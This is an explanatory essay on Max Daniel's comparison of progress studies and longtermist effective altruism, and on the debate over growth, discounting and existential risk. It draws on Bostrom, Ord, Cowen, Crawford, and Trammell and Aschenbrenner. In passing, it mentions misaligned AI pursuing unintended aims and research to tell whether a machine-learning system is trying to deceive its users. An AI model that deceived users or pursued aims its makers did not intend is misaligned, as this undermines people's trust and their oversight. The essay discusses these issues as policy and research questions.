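# Max Daniel's "Progress studies vs. longtermist EA: some differences" and the debate over growth and existential risk

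## What the post says about the two movements

Max Daniel's *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021) is a short essay comparing two intellectual movements that both care about technology and the future. Progress studies, which got its name in 2019, is about how scientific, technological and economic progress happens, and how to sustain and speed it up. Longtermist effective altruism is the part of the effective altruism (EA) movement that prioritizes how the far future goes, and so focuses mostly on preventing catastrophes from which humanity could never recover. Progress advocates worry that invention and growth are slowing down, while longtermists worry that new technology, above all artificial intelligence, could end or ruin humanity's future.

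Daniel worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in April 2024. He posted the essay on 31 May 2021 on the EA Forum, effective altruism's online discussion board. It began as a quick summary for an email conversation, which he first shared on his Shortform page, a place for brief notes, under the title *Longtermist EA vs. human progress/progress studies*. A reader there said it was the best short answer they had seen to a question they kept hearing from people in effective altruism, and suggested turning it into a proper post. The comparison takes up only a few paragraphs. Daniel calls it "somewhat cartoonish" and says that he does not know the progress community well, so it is best read as a longtermist's rough sketch of both movements, shared for others to correct.

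### Where the movements came from

Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen named progress studies in the *Atlantic* in July 2019. Their article, *We Need a New Science of Progress* (2019), defines progress as everything, from science and technology to culture and the running of organizations, that has raised living standards over the last two centuries or so. They complain that scholars study it in fragments. In 1980, for example, the main American funder of medical research gave twelve times as much money to scientists under 40 as to those over 50; by 2019 the older group received five times as much as the younger. Collison and Cowen find that hardly anyone critically examines whether such changes are improvements. They want a field closer to medicine than to biology, which would treat problems as well as understand them. The rate of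 progress matters because gains compound. If living standards rise by 1 percent a year, children grow up to be 35 percent better off than their parents; at 3 percent a year, they are about two and a half times as well off.

Some critics on Twitter complained that the two men had ignored earlier work. Cowen replied on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *We need a new science of progress* (2019), that the essay discusses its forerunners in at least nine paragraphs. The name caught on anyway. Jason Crawford began working full time on a blog called The Roots of Progress, which later became an institute. The magazine *Works in Progress* followed in 2020, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in 2021.

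The founding essay does not mention stagnation. It is mostly about opportunities, such as curing diseases and making poor countries richer. The fear of stagnation comes from Cowen's earlier pamphlet, *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that the American economy had used up its easy gains, such as free land, the spread of schooling, and the one-time leap to electricity and refrigeration, and that median wages had stalled since 1973 as a result. "The great stagnation" now refers to the slowdown in growth and invention across rich countries since about the 1970s. Baskin, introducing an interview with Cowen in *The Point*, presents progress studies as a response to that slowdown. How much invention has slowed is still disputed, because measures of how far new papers and patents break with older work depend on how citation data and changes in patent law are handled.

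The term "longtermism" is equally recent. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed it in October 2017, and his *'Longtermism'* (2019) gives the definition he settled on, the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. "Strong longtermism" makes it *the* key priority. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, keep the milder wording and specify a time scale of thousands or even millions of years. MacAskill wanted a term that would leave open how best to help the far future, and he gave Cowen as an example of someone who thinks that faster economic and technological progress is one of the best ways. An advocate of growth can therefore be a longtermist. The longtermists Daniel describes also believe that preventing existential catastrophe matters most.

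For the longtermist case, Daniel recommends one book, *The Precipice* (2020), by Toby Ord, a colleague at his institute. It defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent collapse of civilization or a locked-in dystopia would also qualify. A dark age that eventually ended would not, however terrible. Ord argues that humanity's power has grown far faster than its wisdom. He opens with a Soviet submarine off Cuba in October 1962. Its captain ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo and the political officer consented, but the submarine did not fire because the flotilla's commander, who happened to be aboard, refused. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and he considers AI that does not share human aims the largest part of that risk.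 He still calls himself an optimist, and the future he hopes for depends on inventions nobody has thought of yet.

### The comparison

Daniel starts with the past, where he sees little disagreement between the two movements. Both regard the Industrial Revolution as an immense gain in human wellbeing and think most people underrate it. This shared view rules out reading longtermists as environmental pessimists who would undo industrial society if they could.

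The two movements differ about the future. According to Daniel, progress advocates see the growth that began with the Industrial Revolution as by far the best thing that ever happened to humanity, and they fear losing it. To them, science seems to be slowing, new ideas are getting harder to find, and economic growth may soon end. They think that because today's universities and economic systems produced the slowdown, ending it will probably take new institutions as well as new technology. They therefore call for a science of progress.

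Longtermists would add the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb to a list of the most consequential developments in history, because these first gave humanity the means to destroy itself. They might also add factory farming, because it was progress for some and horrible for others, at least on moral views that count animals. Factory farming also shows that a technology can work exactly as intended, with no accident or war, and still do great harm to those who had no say in it. On this account, longtermists fear mismanaged progress more than halted progress. Daniel names misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend) and engineered pandemics as their main worries, with a war between the United States and China and extreme climate change as further ones.

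He also briefly grants that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential risk. This follows from the definition, because a humanity stuck forever at today's level would lose nearly all of its potential, even if nobody died. The movements therefore agree that a permanent halt would be a disaster, but they differ over how likely one is and how much a temporary slowdown matters. By Ord's standard, a century of stagnation that later ended would not be an existential catastrophe, just as a temporary dark age would not be, but someone who thinks mainly in generations would see a lost century as about the worst thing that could happen.

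The longtermist remedy is differential progress, which the EA Forum's *Differential progress* defines as speeding up progress that reduces risk and delaying progress that increases it. The idea generalizes an older proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, "differential technological development", which covered only technology. Bostrom offered it as an alternative to slowing down all technology, arguing that it makes sense to treat technologies differently because some raise risk and others lower it. Daniel extends the idea to social change and gives two examples. One is research to make machine-learning systems more transparent, so that people could tell if a system were trying to deceive its users. The other is better norms for publishing "dual-use" biology, meaning research that could help to cure disease or to cause it. The first adds knowledge while the second may mean withholding some,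 so a progress advocate could welcome the transparency research but object to the publication norms.

Daniel ends by saying that the two outlooks are probably closer to each other than either is to any other popular worldview. In his account, longtermists find progress advocates too indiscriminately optimistic and too focused on sustaining progress in general. Progress advocates think that longtermists do too little to secure future growth, and that the dangers they imagine are either not real or ones people can do little about beyond encouraging innovation in general.

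The longtermist complaint has two grounds. One is that progress might be dangerous. The other, which is easy to overlook because the post puts it in a parenthesis, is that longtermists tend to expect progress to speed up whatever anyone does, chiefly because of AI. They therefore expect faster progress than the progress studies movement does, even though they sound gloomier about technology. This expectation weakens the case for working on growth even if progress isn't dangerous. If a great acceleration is coming anyway, one more reform of science funding adds little to it, and influence over its direction is scarcer. Someone with the same values who expects the Great Stagnation to continue will put speeding up growth ahead of steering it.

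### How progress advocates answered

Crawford, by then one of the best-known writers in the field, commented under Daniel's post on 2 June 2021 that it was "a good characterization". The same day, he started his own thread asking longtermists to help him find the crux of the disagreement. Daniel was relieved, because he had been unsure how well he had described the other side.

Tony Morley, a progress advocate who works in risk assessment, had already gone through the Shortform version line by line. He agreed with most of it, including the claim that the two worldviews are close, but he describes the progress movement somewhat differently. He thinks the problem is that most people have yet to enjoy the full benefits of the Industrial Revolution, not that humanity is in danger of losing them. He also sees little need for new science about the causes of progress, because he considers its history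 and main drivers fairly well established. He thinks this knowledge is badly communicated and should be used to motivate people. He draws on Steven Pinker, Hans Rosling, Matt Ridley and others who write about how far living standards have risen, and he repeats Rosling's point that the world can be bad and getting better at the same time.

Morley's view of danger departs even further from Daniel's picture. Daniel described progress advocates as doubting that the risks are real, or that anyone can do much about them directly. Morley writes that civilization is doing too little about unlikely disasters with enormous consequences, including misaligned AI and engineered pandemics. He counts controlling such dangers as part of progress. Coal brought pollution and climate change, and nuclear physics brought the bomb, but he sees the measures that contain these harms as further achievements of the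 same kind. This makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. If every successful safeguard counts as progress, nobody can be against progress, and the question of what to do first is still unanswered. Morley declined to comment on differential progress, the subject of the one passage in which Daniel says what longtermists would do, because it lay outside his expertise.

Daniel conceded in reply that he might have overstated the differences, at least for some people. But he added that the two communities spend their time on such different things that they must really disagree about something. He saw one such disagreement in Morley's answer, where Morley had called factory farming a blessing and a curse, mainly with regard to human diets and development. Daniel wrote that many effective altruists consider it a moral catastrophe because of what it does to the animals, though both groups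 might well support meat grown without slaughter as a remedy.

Part of the mismatch may come from the label. The Shortform title combined "human progress" with "progress studies". Morley speaks for the human progress literature, which is about how much better life has become, while Collison and Cowen ask why it is not improving faster. Daniel dropped "human progress" from the repost's title but kept it in the closing paragraph, where the fear of stagnation he describes is more typical of Cowen's readers than of Rosling's.

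In the comments on Daniel's post, the blogger Applied Divinity Studies complained that the progress community was not reasoning well about existential risk. Peter Hartree, who knew the EA side better, thought this unlikely in Cowen's case because Cowen had surely heard the arguments, so the disagreement was probably an interesting one. Hartree attributed part of the difference between the two sides to temperament and training, since leading effective altruists more often come from academic philosophy and leading progress advocates from business or the laboratory. He joked that when faced with a high-stakes unknown, the philosophers call for more research while the builders want to try something quickly and see what happens. The division is loose, though, as Cowen once wrote a paper against discounting the future with the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, and Collison had read *The Precipice*.

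### What Daniel left out

Daniel warns that both communities hold a wide range of views, and he acknowledges that his summary leaves two gaps. It doesn't cover differences in underlying ethics. It also doesn't explain why some progress advocates estimate existential risk this century to be so much lower than longtermists do, or how the two camps might differ over the best way to reduce it. Most of the dispute is about these missing topics, which raise three questions.

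The ethical gap affects how much weight to give faster growth. Someone who counts all generations equally and expects humanity to last for millions of years has reason to care far more about survival than about reaching a given level of wealth a few decades sooner. This reasoning applies less to someone who cares mostly about people now alive or expects civilization to last only a few more centuries.

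The differing estimates of risk depend on whether one thinks faster progress makes catastrophe more or less likely. Growth can bring dangerous inventions sooner, but it can also fund protection against them. It may also affect the odds of a world war, which Hartree listed among the topics on which the two camps would probably give different answers.

The remaining question, about the best way to reduce risk, is whether anyone can identify dangerous technologies in advance and avoid them. Differential progress depends on this ability. If nobody can tell protective inventions from dangerous ones early enough, encouraging innovation in general may be the best available policy, as the progress advocates in Daniel's sketch maintain. Hartree thought that differential progress seemed right in theory and that the work of applying it had barely begun.

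## How much speed is worth if the future is long

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen gives the welfare of future generations the same weight as that of the present one. He concludes that the most moral thing to do is to maximize growth now, since gains made now compound for everyone who comes later. He discussed the book with the physicist Sean Carroll in Preposterous Universe's *Tyler Cowen on Maximizing Growth and Thinking for the Future*. Longtermists also weight all generations equally, but they give survival much higher priority than faster growth, largely because they expect a much longer future than Cowen does.

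### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the standard statement of the longtermist argument, begins by arguing for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than ten trillion lives. By that count, settling them one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity.

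Bostrom then compares the loss from settling space later with the loss from never settling it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing people do today is likely to shift the date of settlement by more than years or decades. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He therefore sums up the utilitarian's duty in the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers who use that phrase usually mean the loss if humanity never expands, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay.

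The argument works for any view that adds up what is good in people's lives without giving it less weight because there are many people or because they live later, so it doesn't require utilitarianism. Bostrom thinks it still holds if the future is discounted somewhat, but it would fail at the rates economists commonly use. At 3 percent a year, a benefit a thousand years away counts for less than a trillionth of the same benefit today. The argument also assumes that arriving sooner would add good years at the start without taking any from the end, which Ord has since questioned.

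### Why growth has to slow

The argument also needs the premise that growth eventually levels off. Ben Eisenpress, commenting under Daniel's post, asked why it would matter if progress came a few hundred or even a few thousand years sooner in a civilization that lasts for millions of years. Crawford said he didn't understand the framing. A higher growth rate differs from a fixed head start because the gap it opens keeps widening.

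That would be right if exponential growth could go on forever. Daniel replied that physical limits would end it within thousands of years, if not hundreds. At recent rates, the world economy would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. The galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support an economy equal to 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. Energy would run out sooner, because if demand for power keeps growing as it has, humanity will need the sun's whole output in about 1,350 years and that of every star in the Milky Way in about 2,450.

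Expanding into space would not stop economic growth from eventually slowing. A civilization that spreads in all directions at the speed of light, the fastest physics allows, controls a sphere whose radius grows in proportion to time, so its volume grows with the cube of time. This growth is polynomial, and its percentage rate keeps falling. After t years the rate is at most 3/t a year, which is 0.3 percent after a thousand years and 0.0003 percent after a million. Since there is also a limit to how much value anyone can get from a unit of energy, economic growth has to slow too.

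Faster growth therefore mostly changes the date at which humanity gets near the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is a trillion times today's output. The economy would reach it in about 1,400 years at 2 percent annual growth and in about 935 years at 3 percent. The faster path adds some 460 years at the ceiling, about one part in two million of a billion-year future. Raising the chance of survival by about 0.00005 percentage points would be worth as much.

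The same percentage point of growth makes a large difference if the future is short. Daniel gives the example of a civilization that ends in 500 years. Its economy doubles about 14 times before the end if it grows at 2 percent a year, and about 21 times at 3 percent. The seven extra doublings make it roughly a hundred times richer, which he thinks is about the difference between the world of 1900 and today's. He asks readers to imagine the ancient Greeks choosing whether civilization would end at the level of 1900 or 2020.

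A comment on Crawford's 2021 thread, *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, draws this contrast with an everyday analogy ("XR" is short for existential risk). Crawford had pictured humanity in a car on the highway of progress. The commenter replied that how fast to drive depends on whether the journey is a road trip or a move to a new home. On a road trip the vacation is short, so driving too cautiously means seeing very little, but a family that is moving for good can take its time as long as it gets there.

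### Cowen's seven hundred years

In a 2020 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Tyler Cowen said that his case for growth needs a time horizon that is neither too short nor too long. If civilization could last long enough, he said, people would care only about safety and not about growth. He recalled once guessing, half joking, that humanity had another 700 or 800 years left.

His reason is that a major war, though unlikely in any given year, will happen given enough time. He asks what the world will be like when a nuclear weapon costs $50,000. He expects civilization as we know it to end, but not every human to die.

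An average of 700 more years is a gloomier forecast for the distant future than it sounds, but for the next century it is no gloomier than Ord's. If the danger is the same every year, it implies a risk of about 0.14 percent a year, or 13 percent a century, while Ord's estimate for the next hundred years is one in six. The two men have somewhat different disasters in mind, but they could agree about this century and still disagree about what to do, because Ord thinks humanity can lower the risk and keep it low. Adding a percentage point to the chance of survival is worth about 1 percent of the years ahead. That is ten million years if humanity can expect a billion, but only seven if the risk doesn't fall and it can expect 700.

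Cowen thinks the stars are too far apart for humanity to spread so widely that no single war could wipe it out. He also worries that people who believed this was possible would become obsessed with settling galaxies and stop caring about the Earth.

A longtermist can reply that nobody should be sure of the 700 years. Even a 1 percent chance of a billion-year future adds ten million years to the expected length of the future, far more than the other 99 percent contributes. Cowen answers that this is a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven should decide how one lives, and that such arguments shouldn't guide people on Earth. That may be reasonable, but it is a separate objection to the arithmetic, and without it the short horizon doesn't answer the longtermist.

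A short horizon also leaves open how much danger is acceptable for the sake of growth. In Cato Unbound's *What Happens When We Risk Civilization Itself* (2019), Eli Dourado imagines an action with an even chance of tripling the world's wealth or destroying civilization. On average, it increases wealth by 50 percent. Dourado expects Cowen would refuse the gamble as unethical, but complains that Cowen's framework does too little to explain why.

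### How far ahead anyone can see

Crawford rejects Cowen's premise. He wants civilization to last for millions or billions of years, but he doubts that anyone can reason about such spans. He called the argument from physics interesting and much better than pointing out that the Earth is finite, but he did not trust himself to extrapolate over so many orders of magnitude. Faster-than-light travel might prove possible, though he thought it unlikely. More plausibly, value might come to depend on how matter is arranged rather than how much of it there is, which would leave far more room for growth. He asked whether longtermists, even if they refuse to discount the far future on moral grounds, shouldn't at some point apply an "epistemic discount" for not knowing what it holds.

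He was still reporting this attitude in 2024, when he said in an Asterisk interview, *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue*, that progress advocates commonly respond to longtermism by denying that anyone knows what the long-term future holds or can influence it in a controlled way. The philosopher Christian Tarsney addresses the same worry in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. The stakes may grow as one looks further ahead, but the effects of present actions also become harder to predict. Whether the far future should dominate depends on whether the stakes grow faster than predictability declines.

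Daniel conceded to Crawford that he was not certain value depends on physical resources. But he thought it must at least involve processing information, and a given amount of energy allows only so much computing. He added that if people are badly wrong about physics or value, they are probably wrong about much else too. In such a world, he would have no idea what to do and no particular reason to favor growth.

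That reply seems right about the limits to growth. The epistemic discount does more damage to the claim that saving humanity now secures a vast future. Extinction is permanent, so we don't need to forecast how long its effects would last, but the claim also depends on a forecast that humanity won't die out next century if it survives this one. Advocates of growth have a similar problem, because a reform adopted today would have to keep raising the growth rate for centuries to produce anything like Daniel's hundredfold difference.

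### If people now alive count for more

Crawford also objects to the equal weights. He is more interested in actual lives than in potential ones, and dislikes the idea that people today should suffer for the sake of people who don't exist yet. He still gives future lives some weight, and calls the matter a paradox he hasn't resolved. He says he isn't an altruist but a kind of enlightened egoist, with a selfish interest in cooperation, relationships and even posterity. He thinks he would probably discount the future much less if medicine cured aging and he could expect to live indefinitely.

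On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody who exists or will exist. Crawford said he was more sympathetic to that view than to the one behind Bostrom's ratio. Bostrom had considered it in the last part of his 2003 paper. On that view, he wrote, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. That makes it a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, very important but not overriding. The calculation changes if some people now alive might live to enjoy a far better future. Speed then has a value of its own, because they need technology to arrive before they die, and they have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

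More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) worked out this trade-off for AI that far surpasses human abilities in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would cure aging and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises the life expectancy of people now alive if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would drop to 33 percent.

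He also asks how long it would be best to delay the launch while safety research lowers the risk. With each year of waiting, the average person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the benefits arrive. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by five percentage points, which is well worth the delay. Once the risk falls to about 19 percent, another year lowers it by only about two points, which is too little to justify the wait. The best delay is therefore 9.4 years. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best delay is about eight months, and if it starts at 5 percent, there is no reason to wait.

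*Astronomical Waste* implies that a year's delay would be worth accepting if it reduced existential risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. In the 2026 model, a year's delay would be worthwhile for people alive today only if it reduced the risk by about two percentage points. That is some twenty million times as much, and few disagreements about the facts could make so large a difference.

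The results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depend heavily on the centuries of extra life, so discounting the future can change them. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent of its current level each year, people who don't discount should launch at once, while people who discount at 3 percent a year should wait 29 years. Discounting shrinks the reward much more than the danger, because the danger is immediate and most of the reward is far off. But if life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, even people who discount at that rate should launch at once. The old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. Bostrom advises moving quickly toward the capability and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He left the analysis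 that counts future generations for later work.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and he objects partly because the race to superintelligence may kill him before he reaches 65. So concern for people now alive, including oneself, can also be a reason for caution.

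Counting years of life may also leave out much of what existing people want. Lukas Gloor argued in a 2021 reply to Daniel that someone who sees no value in creating new people could still care a great deal about extinction, because many people alive now want humanity to go on. A participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a similar point about people who want their children to have happy lives or simply don't want the world to end. On this view the far future has some weight, but only as much as living people care about it, which is probably far less than Bostrom's ratio requires.

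### Pascal's mugging

Crawford also objected to multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. You don't believe him, but if the reward is big enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth makes handing over the wallet the better bet on average. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning.

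If one percentage point of risk is worth ten million years, Crawford pointed out, then 0.001 of a percentage point is worth 10,000 years. He asked whether longtermists would really delay progress for longer than recorded history to reduce risk by that much. He also argued that if faster progress could end poverty a century sooner, failing to speed it up would itself be close to a global catastrophe, and he suspected longtermists would accept that for a tiny gain in safety. Views this extreme do appear in longtermist writing. Tarsney quotes a claim from Bostrom's later work that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than a billion human lives.

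Most of the people who answered Crawford denied that their case depends on astronomical numbers. One guessed that the AI safety community as a whole could lower existential risk by about three percentage points. Another thought the danger high enough that work on AI and biological risks does more per unit of effort than the progress studies agenda, even for people now alive. If these estimates are roughly right, nobody needs astronomical numbers to justify the work. But the first commenter gave the three-point figure off the top of their head, and Crawford noted that he was worried about how much any particular program could change the risk, which may be very little even when the risk is large.

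Several replies applied his argument to progress studies. A single experiment, or a single donation to a campaign for more science funding, is also very unlikely to make the difference, but people support them because many small contributions add up. Progress studies also multiplies small effects over long periods. For example, a minuscule increase in the world's growth rate, compounded for centuries, would make one researcher's work worth billions of dollars a year.

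The longtermists in the thread disagreed about the extreme trade. One would accept 10,000 years of delay to reduce existential risk by 0.001 of a percentage point "in the abstract", but added that in practice nobody can recognize so small a reduction, and anyone with a plausible scheme could claim to offer one. Another refused to accept ten million years of delay for the same reduction, because everyone now alive would die without the longer life that advanced technology might bring. This commenter also noted that Bostrom himself doesn't give total utilitarianism all the weight. A third thought that most longtermists would refuse to make an arbitrarily large sacrifice for an arbitrarily small reduction. Crawford was glad to hear it. But longtermists who refuse the trade are giving weight to something besides the expected size of the future, and they need to explain how much.

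### Bargaining between worldviews

Daniel suggested imagining someone torn between worldview A, which sets priorities by what happens over trillions of years, and worldview B, which covers only the next few centuries. B might rest on a forecast like Cowen's, an ethics like Crawford's, or a policy of distrusting arguments about the distant future. The usual method is to measure the stakes under each worldview on one scale and multiply by the probability that it is right. Suppose a decision could avert a quintillion deaths if A is right, while a trillion lives are at stake if B is right. Even someone who gives A a 1 percent chance will then find that it outweighs B ten thousand times over, so in practice B never affects the decision.

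The alternative is to treat A and B as two groups of people who have to reach an agreement. Most people feel that a large group should make some concessions to a small one, and shouldn't win every time just because it has more at stake. Philosophers have tried to make this precise. One method, variance normalization, rescales the views so that each has the same spread between its better and worse options, which stops a view from dominating just because it uses bigger numbers. Another is to imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to how plausible it seems, and the delegates can trade votes. Such a parliament could spend most of its effort on survival and some on growth. But the outcome depends on the rules of the bargain, and there is no agreed way to choose them.

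Daniel said this kind of argument had the best chance of persuading him to give a significant part of his income to progress studies, better than any attempt to show that longtermists should favor growth on their own terms. But he didn't find any version of B plausible enough. Helping friends and impartial concern for everyone who will ever live both made sense to him, but maximizing value over the next few centuries seemed an awkward compromise between the two. He also doubted that a different bargain would change much, because he thought existential risk this century was so high, and people's ability to reduce it good enough, that he might well put reducing it first even if he looked only a few generations ahead.

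## Whether faster progress makes catastrophe more or less likely

Bostrom treats speed and survival as separate goals in his ratio. If faster progress also changes the odds of catastrophe, even a small effect on survival will outweigh all of growth's other effects, at least for a longtermist.

Ord raised a simple form of this problem in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagines a burst of progress that permanently puts everything, from science to moral norms, a year ahead of schedule. Suppose humanity has four years left, and the quality of life in those years would be 10, 11, 12 and 13, a total of 46. If the end comes on the same date as before, starting a year ahead gives 11, 12, 13 and 14, a total of 50, because humanity skips the year at 10 and gains one at 14. But if the end also comes a year sooner, only 11, 12 and 13 remain, a total of 36. Ord compares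 this last case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

Faster progress doesn't change when humanity ends if the cause is an asteroid or the death of the sun, but it does if humanity ends itself, for example through nuclear war or by running out of resources too early. Ord doesn't say which is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing that progress is bad. He argues that the history of rising living standards can't settle the matter, because we can't tell from it whether progress is also bringing the end closer.

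The possible gain may be much larger than the possible loss. Humanity loses one year at today's quality of life whether the end is moving or fixed, but with a fixed end it also gains a year at the final quality. In the example, advancing progress is a good bet only if the chance of a fixed end is above 71 percent. If the final quality were 100 instead of 14, that threshold would fall to 10 percent. Ord's argument therefore gives someone who expects life to become vastly better little reason to slow progress. But the argument covers only changes to the date of the end, and faster progress might also change whether a catastrophe happens at all.

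### Time spent in danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner, now an AI investor, addressed that question in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a draft he wrote as a summer fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. Daniel, who had helped organize the fellowship, commented that the draft was among the most exciting research he had seen in years, so he knew its case for growth when he compared the two movements. Aschenbrenner later presented that case to the progress community in *The Risks of Stagnation*, published in Works in Progress. He then rebuilt the model with Philip Trammell, the economist who had supervised the draft.

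In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start from the hazard rate, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The sum of the hazard rate over all future years is the cumulative risk, X, and the probability that humanity survives forever is e^(−X). At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, a century adds 0.1 to X, and the chance of surviving that century is about 90 percent. If the rate stays at 0.1 percent, X is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero. If it halves every century, X is 0.2 and the chance is 82 percent.

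Suppose the annual hazard depends only on the level of technology. This is called state risk. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since they are dangerous every year they exist. If humanity spends 200 years at a stage where the annual hazard is 0.1 percent, it has an 82 percent chance of surviving that stage. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 100 years and the chance rises to 90 percent. Faster progress may bring a more dangerous stage sooner, but each stage is shorter, so the total risk falls.

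That holds if the hazard eventually falls fast enough to make X finite. If it doesn't, humanity is doomed anyway, so speeding up can't make survival less likely. A permanent halt is the worst choice, because some hazard remains every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to get through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if the century were repeated enough times, humanity would presumably fail.

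Ord's end date moves because, in his example, a particular discovery leads to extinction soon after someone makes it, however quickly humanity got there. In the state-risk model, each level of technology instead carries a chance of catastrophe per year, so humanity can reduce the danger from any level by leaving it sooner. Faster growth can still shorten humanity's expected future in this model, as in Ord's example, if humanity is doomed, because growth may then bring it to a permanently dangerous level sooner.

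### Why richer societies might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner propose an "existential risk Kuznets curve" to explain why the hazard would eventually fall. Economists call a pattern a Kuznets curve if it rises and then falls as countries get richer, as some think pollution does. They argue that poor societies accept danger for the sake of growth, but as societies get richer they have more to lose and less need for further consumption, so they spend more on safety.

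In the model, technology determines A, the most that society could consume. A planner chooses x, the share of A that people actually consume, and gives up the rest for safety by spending it on protection or banning risky products. The yearly hazard is c × A^α × x^β, where c is a constant. If x stays the same, better technology raises the hazard. But because β is larger than α, a society can always lower the hazard by keeping consumption constant and putting all its new capacity into safety.

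How much safety the planner buys depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption grows. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by half if γ is 1 and by three quarters if γ is 2. The planner gives up consumption until another 1 percent of it is worth as much as the safety it would buy. The value of that 1 percent is proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption. The value of the safety is proportional to the hazard times the value of humanity's whole future.

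If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve life, so the value of the future levels off. The hazard must then fall in proportion to C^(1−γ). At γ = 1.5, it halves each time consumption quadruples, and steady growth makes X finite. If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the value of the extra consumption, and the hazard settles at a constant level. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls, but too slowly for X to be finite. Lasting survival is therefore possible only if γ is above 1. Most estimates based on people's choices about saving and risk put γ above 1, but nobody knows whether the same value applies to how a society should treat extinction.

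The paper illustrates this with 2 percent growth, a 2 percent discount rate, a γ of 1.5 and a present hazard of 0.1 percent a year. In this example, the hazard rises for about 25 more years and then declines, and humanity's chance of surviving for good is about 65 percent. A sudden leap in technology equal to ten years of growth raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips the risk of the next ten years.

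By Bostrom's arithmetic, cutting existential risk by 0.7 percentage points would justify a delay of millions of years, so a longtermist who trusted the model would want faster growth for the sake of safety. But advancing the whole world's technology by ten years would take enormous effort, and one person who replied to Crawford in 2021 guessed that the AI safety community could reduce risk by about four times as much. The authors also chose some of the model's numbers to make their graph clear.

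The benefit also comes late. The hazard is still rising at the time of the leap, so the leap at first makes it higher than it would have been. Over the next 15 years, the risk of catastrophe rises from about 1.7 percent without the leap to 2.1 percent with it. The argument is therefore weaker for someone who cares mostly about people now alive, as Crawford does, than for a longtermist.

Lasting survival also requires growth to continue indefinitely, which conflicts with the physical limits Daniel described to Crawford. With the illustration's numbers, technology must grow faster than the fifth power of time, but expanding into space at the speed of light gives only the third power. If output stopped at a trillion times today's level, the model's hazard would settle at roughly 1 in 160,000 a year. Humanity could then expect a long future, but one far shorter than a billion years, unless the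 planner cared more about distant generations and spent more on safety.

### When speed doesn't help

Some of the risk from new technology comes from developing it, regardless of how long humanity then lives with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. Bostrom compares developing technology to drawing balls from an urn that may contain one that destroys civilization. Suppose ten experiments lie ahead, each with a 1 percent chance of destroying civilization. The chance of surviving all ten is about 90 percent, whether they take five years or ten. Slowing down would therefore not reduce the risk, though stopping before the last experiment would.

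Speed matters if it changes the danger of each experiment. If nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next, the risk of each might rise to 1.5 percent, and the chance of surviving all ten would fall to 86 percent. But if one set of precautions protects against several experiments, running them together could be safer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. When ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time, so the total hazard stays the same. Without a policy response, faster progress lowers the total hazard when ζ is below 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1.

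A good policy response can make faster progress safer. With the values in the illustration, a brief acceleration lowers total risk for any ζ below 5 once the planner has started spending on safety. This depends on precautions that cost no more for many experiments than for one, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, rather than safety equipment that every laboratory needs. The authors say this part of the model is far from a thorough study.

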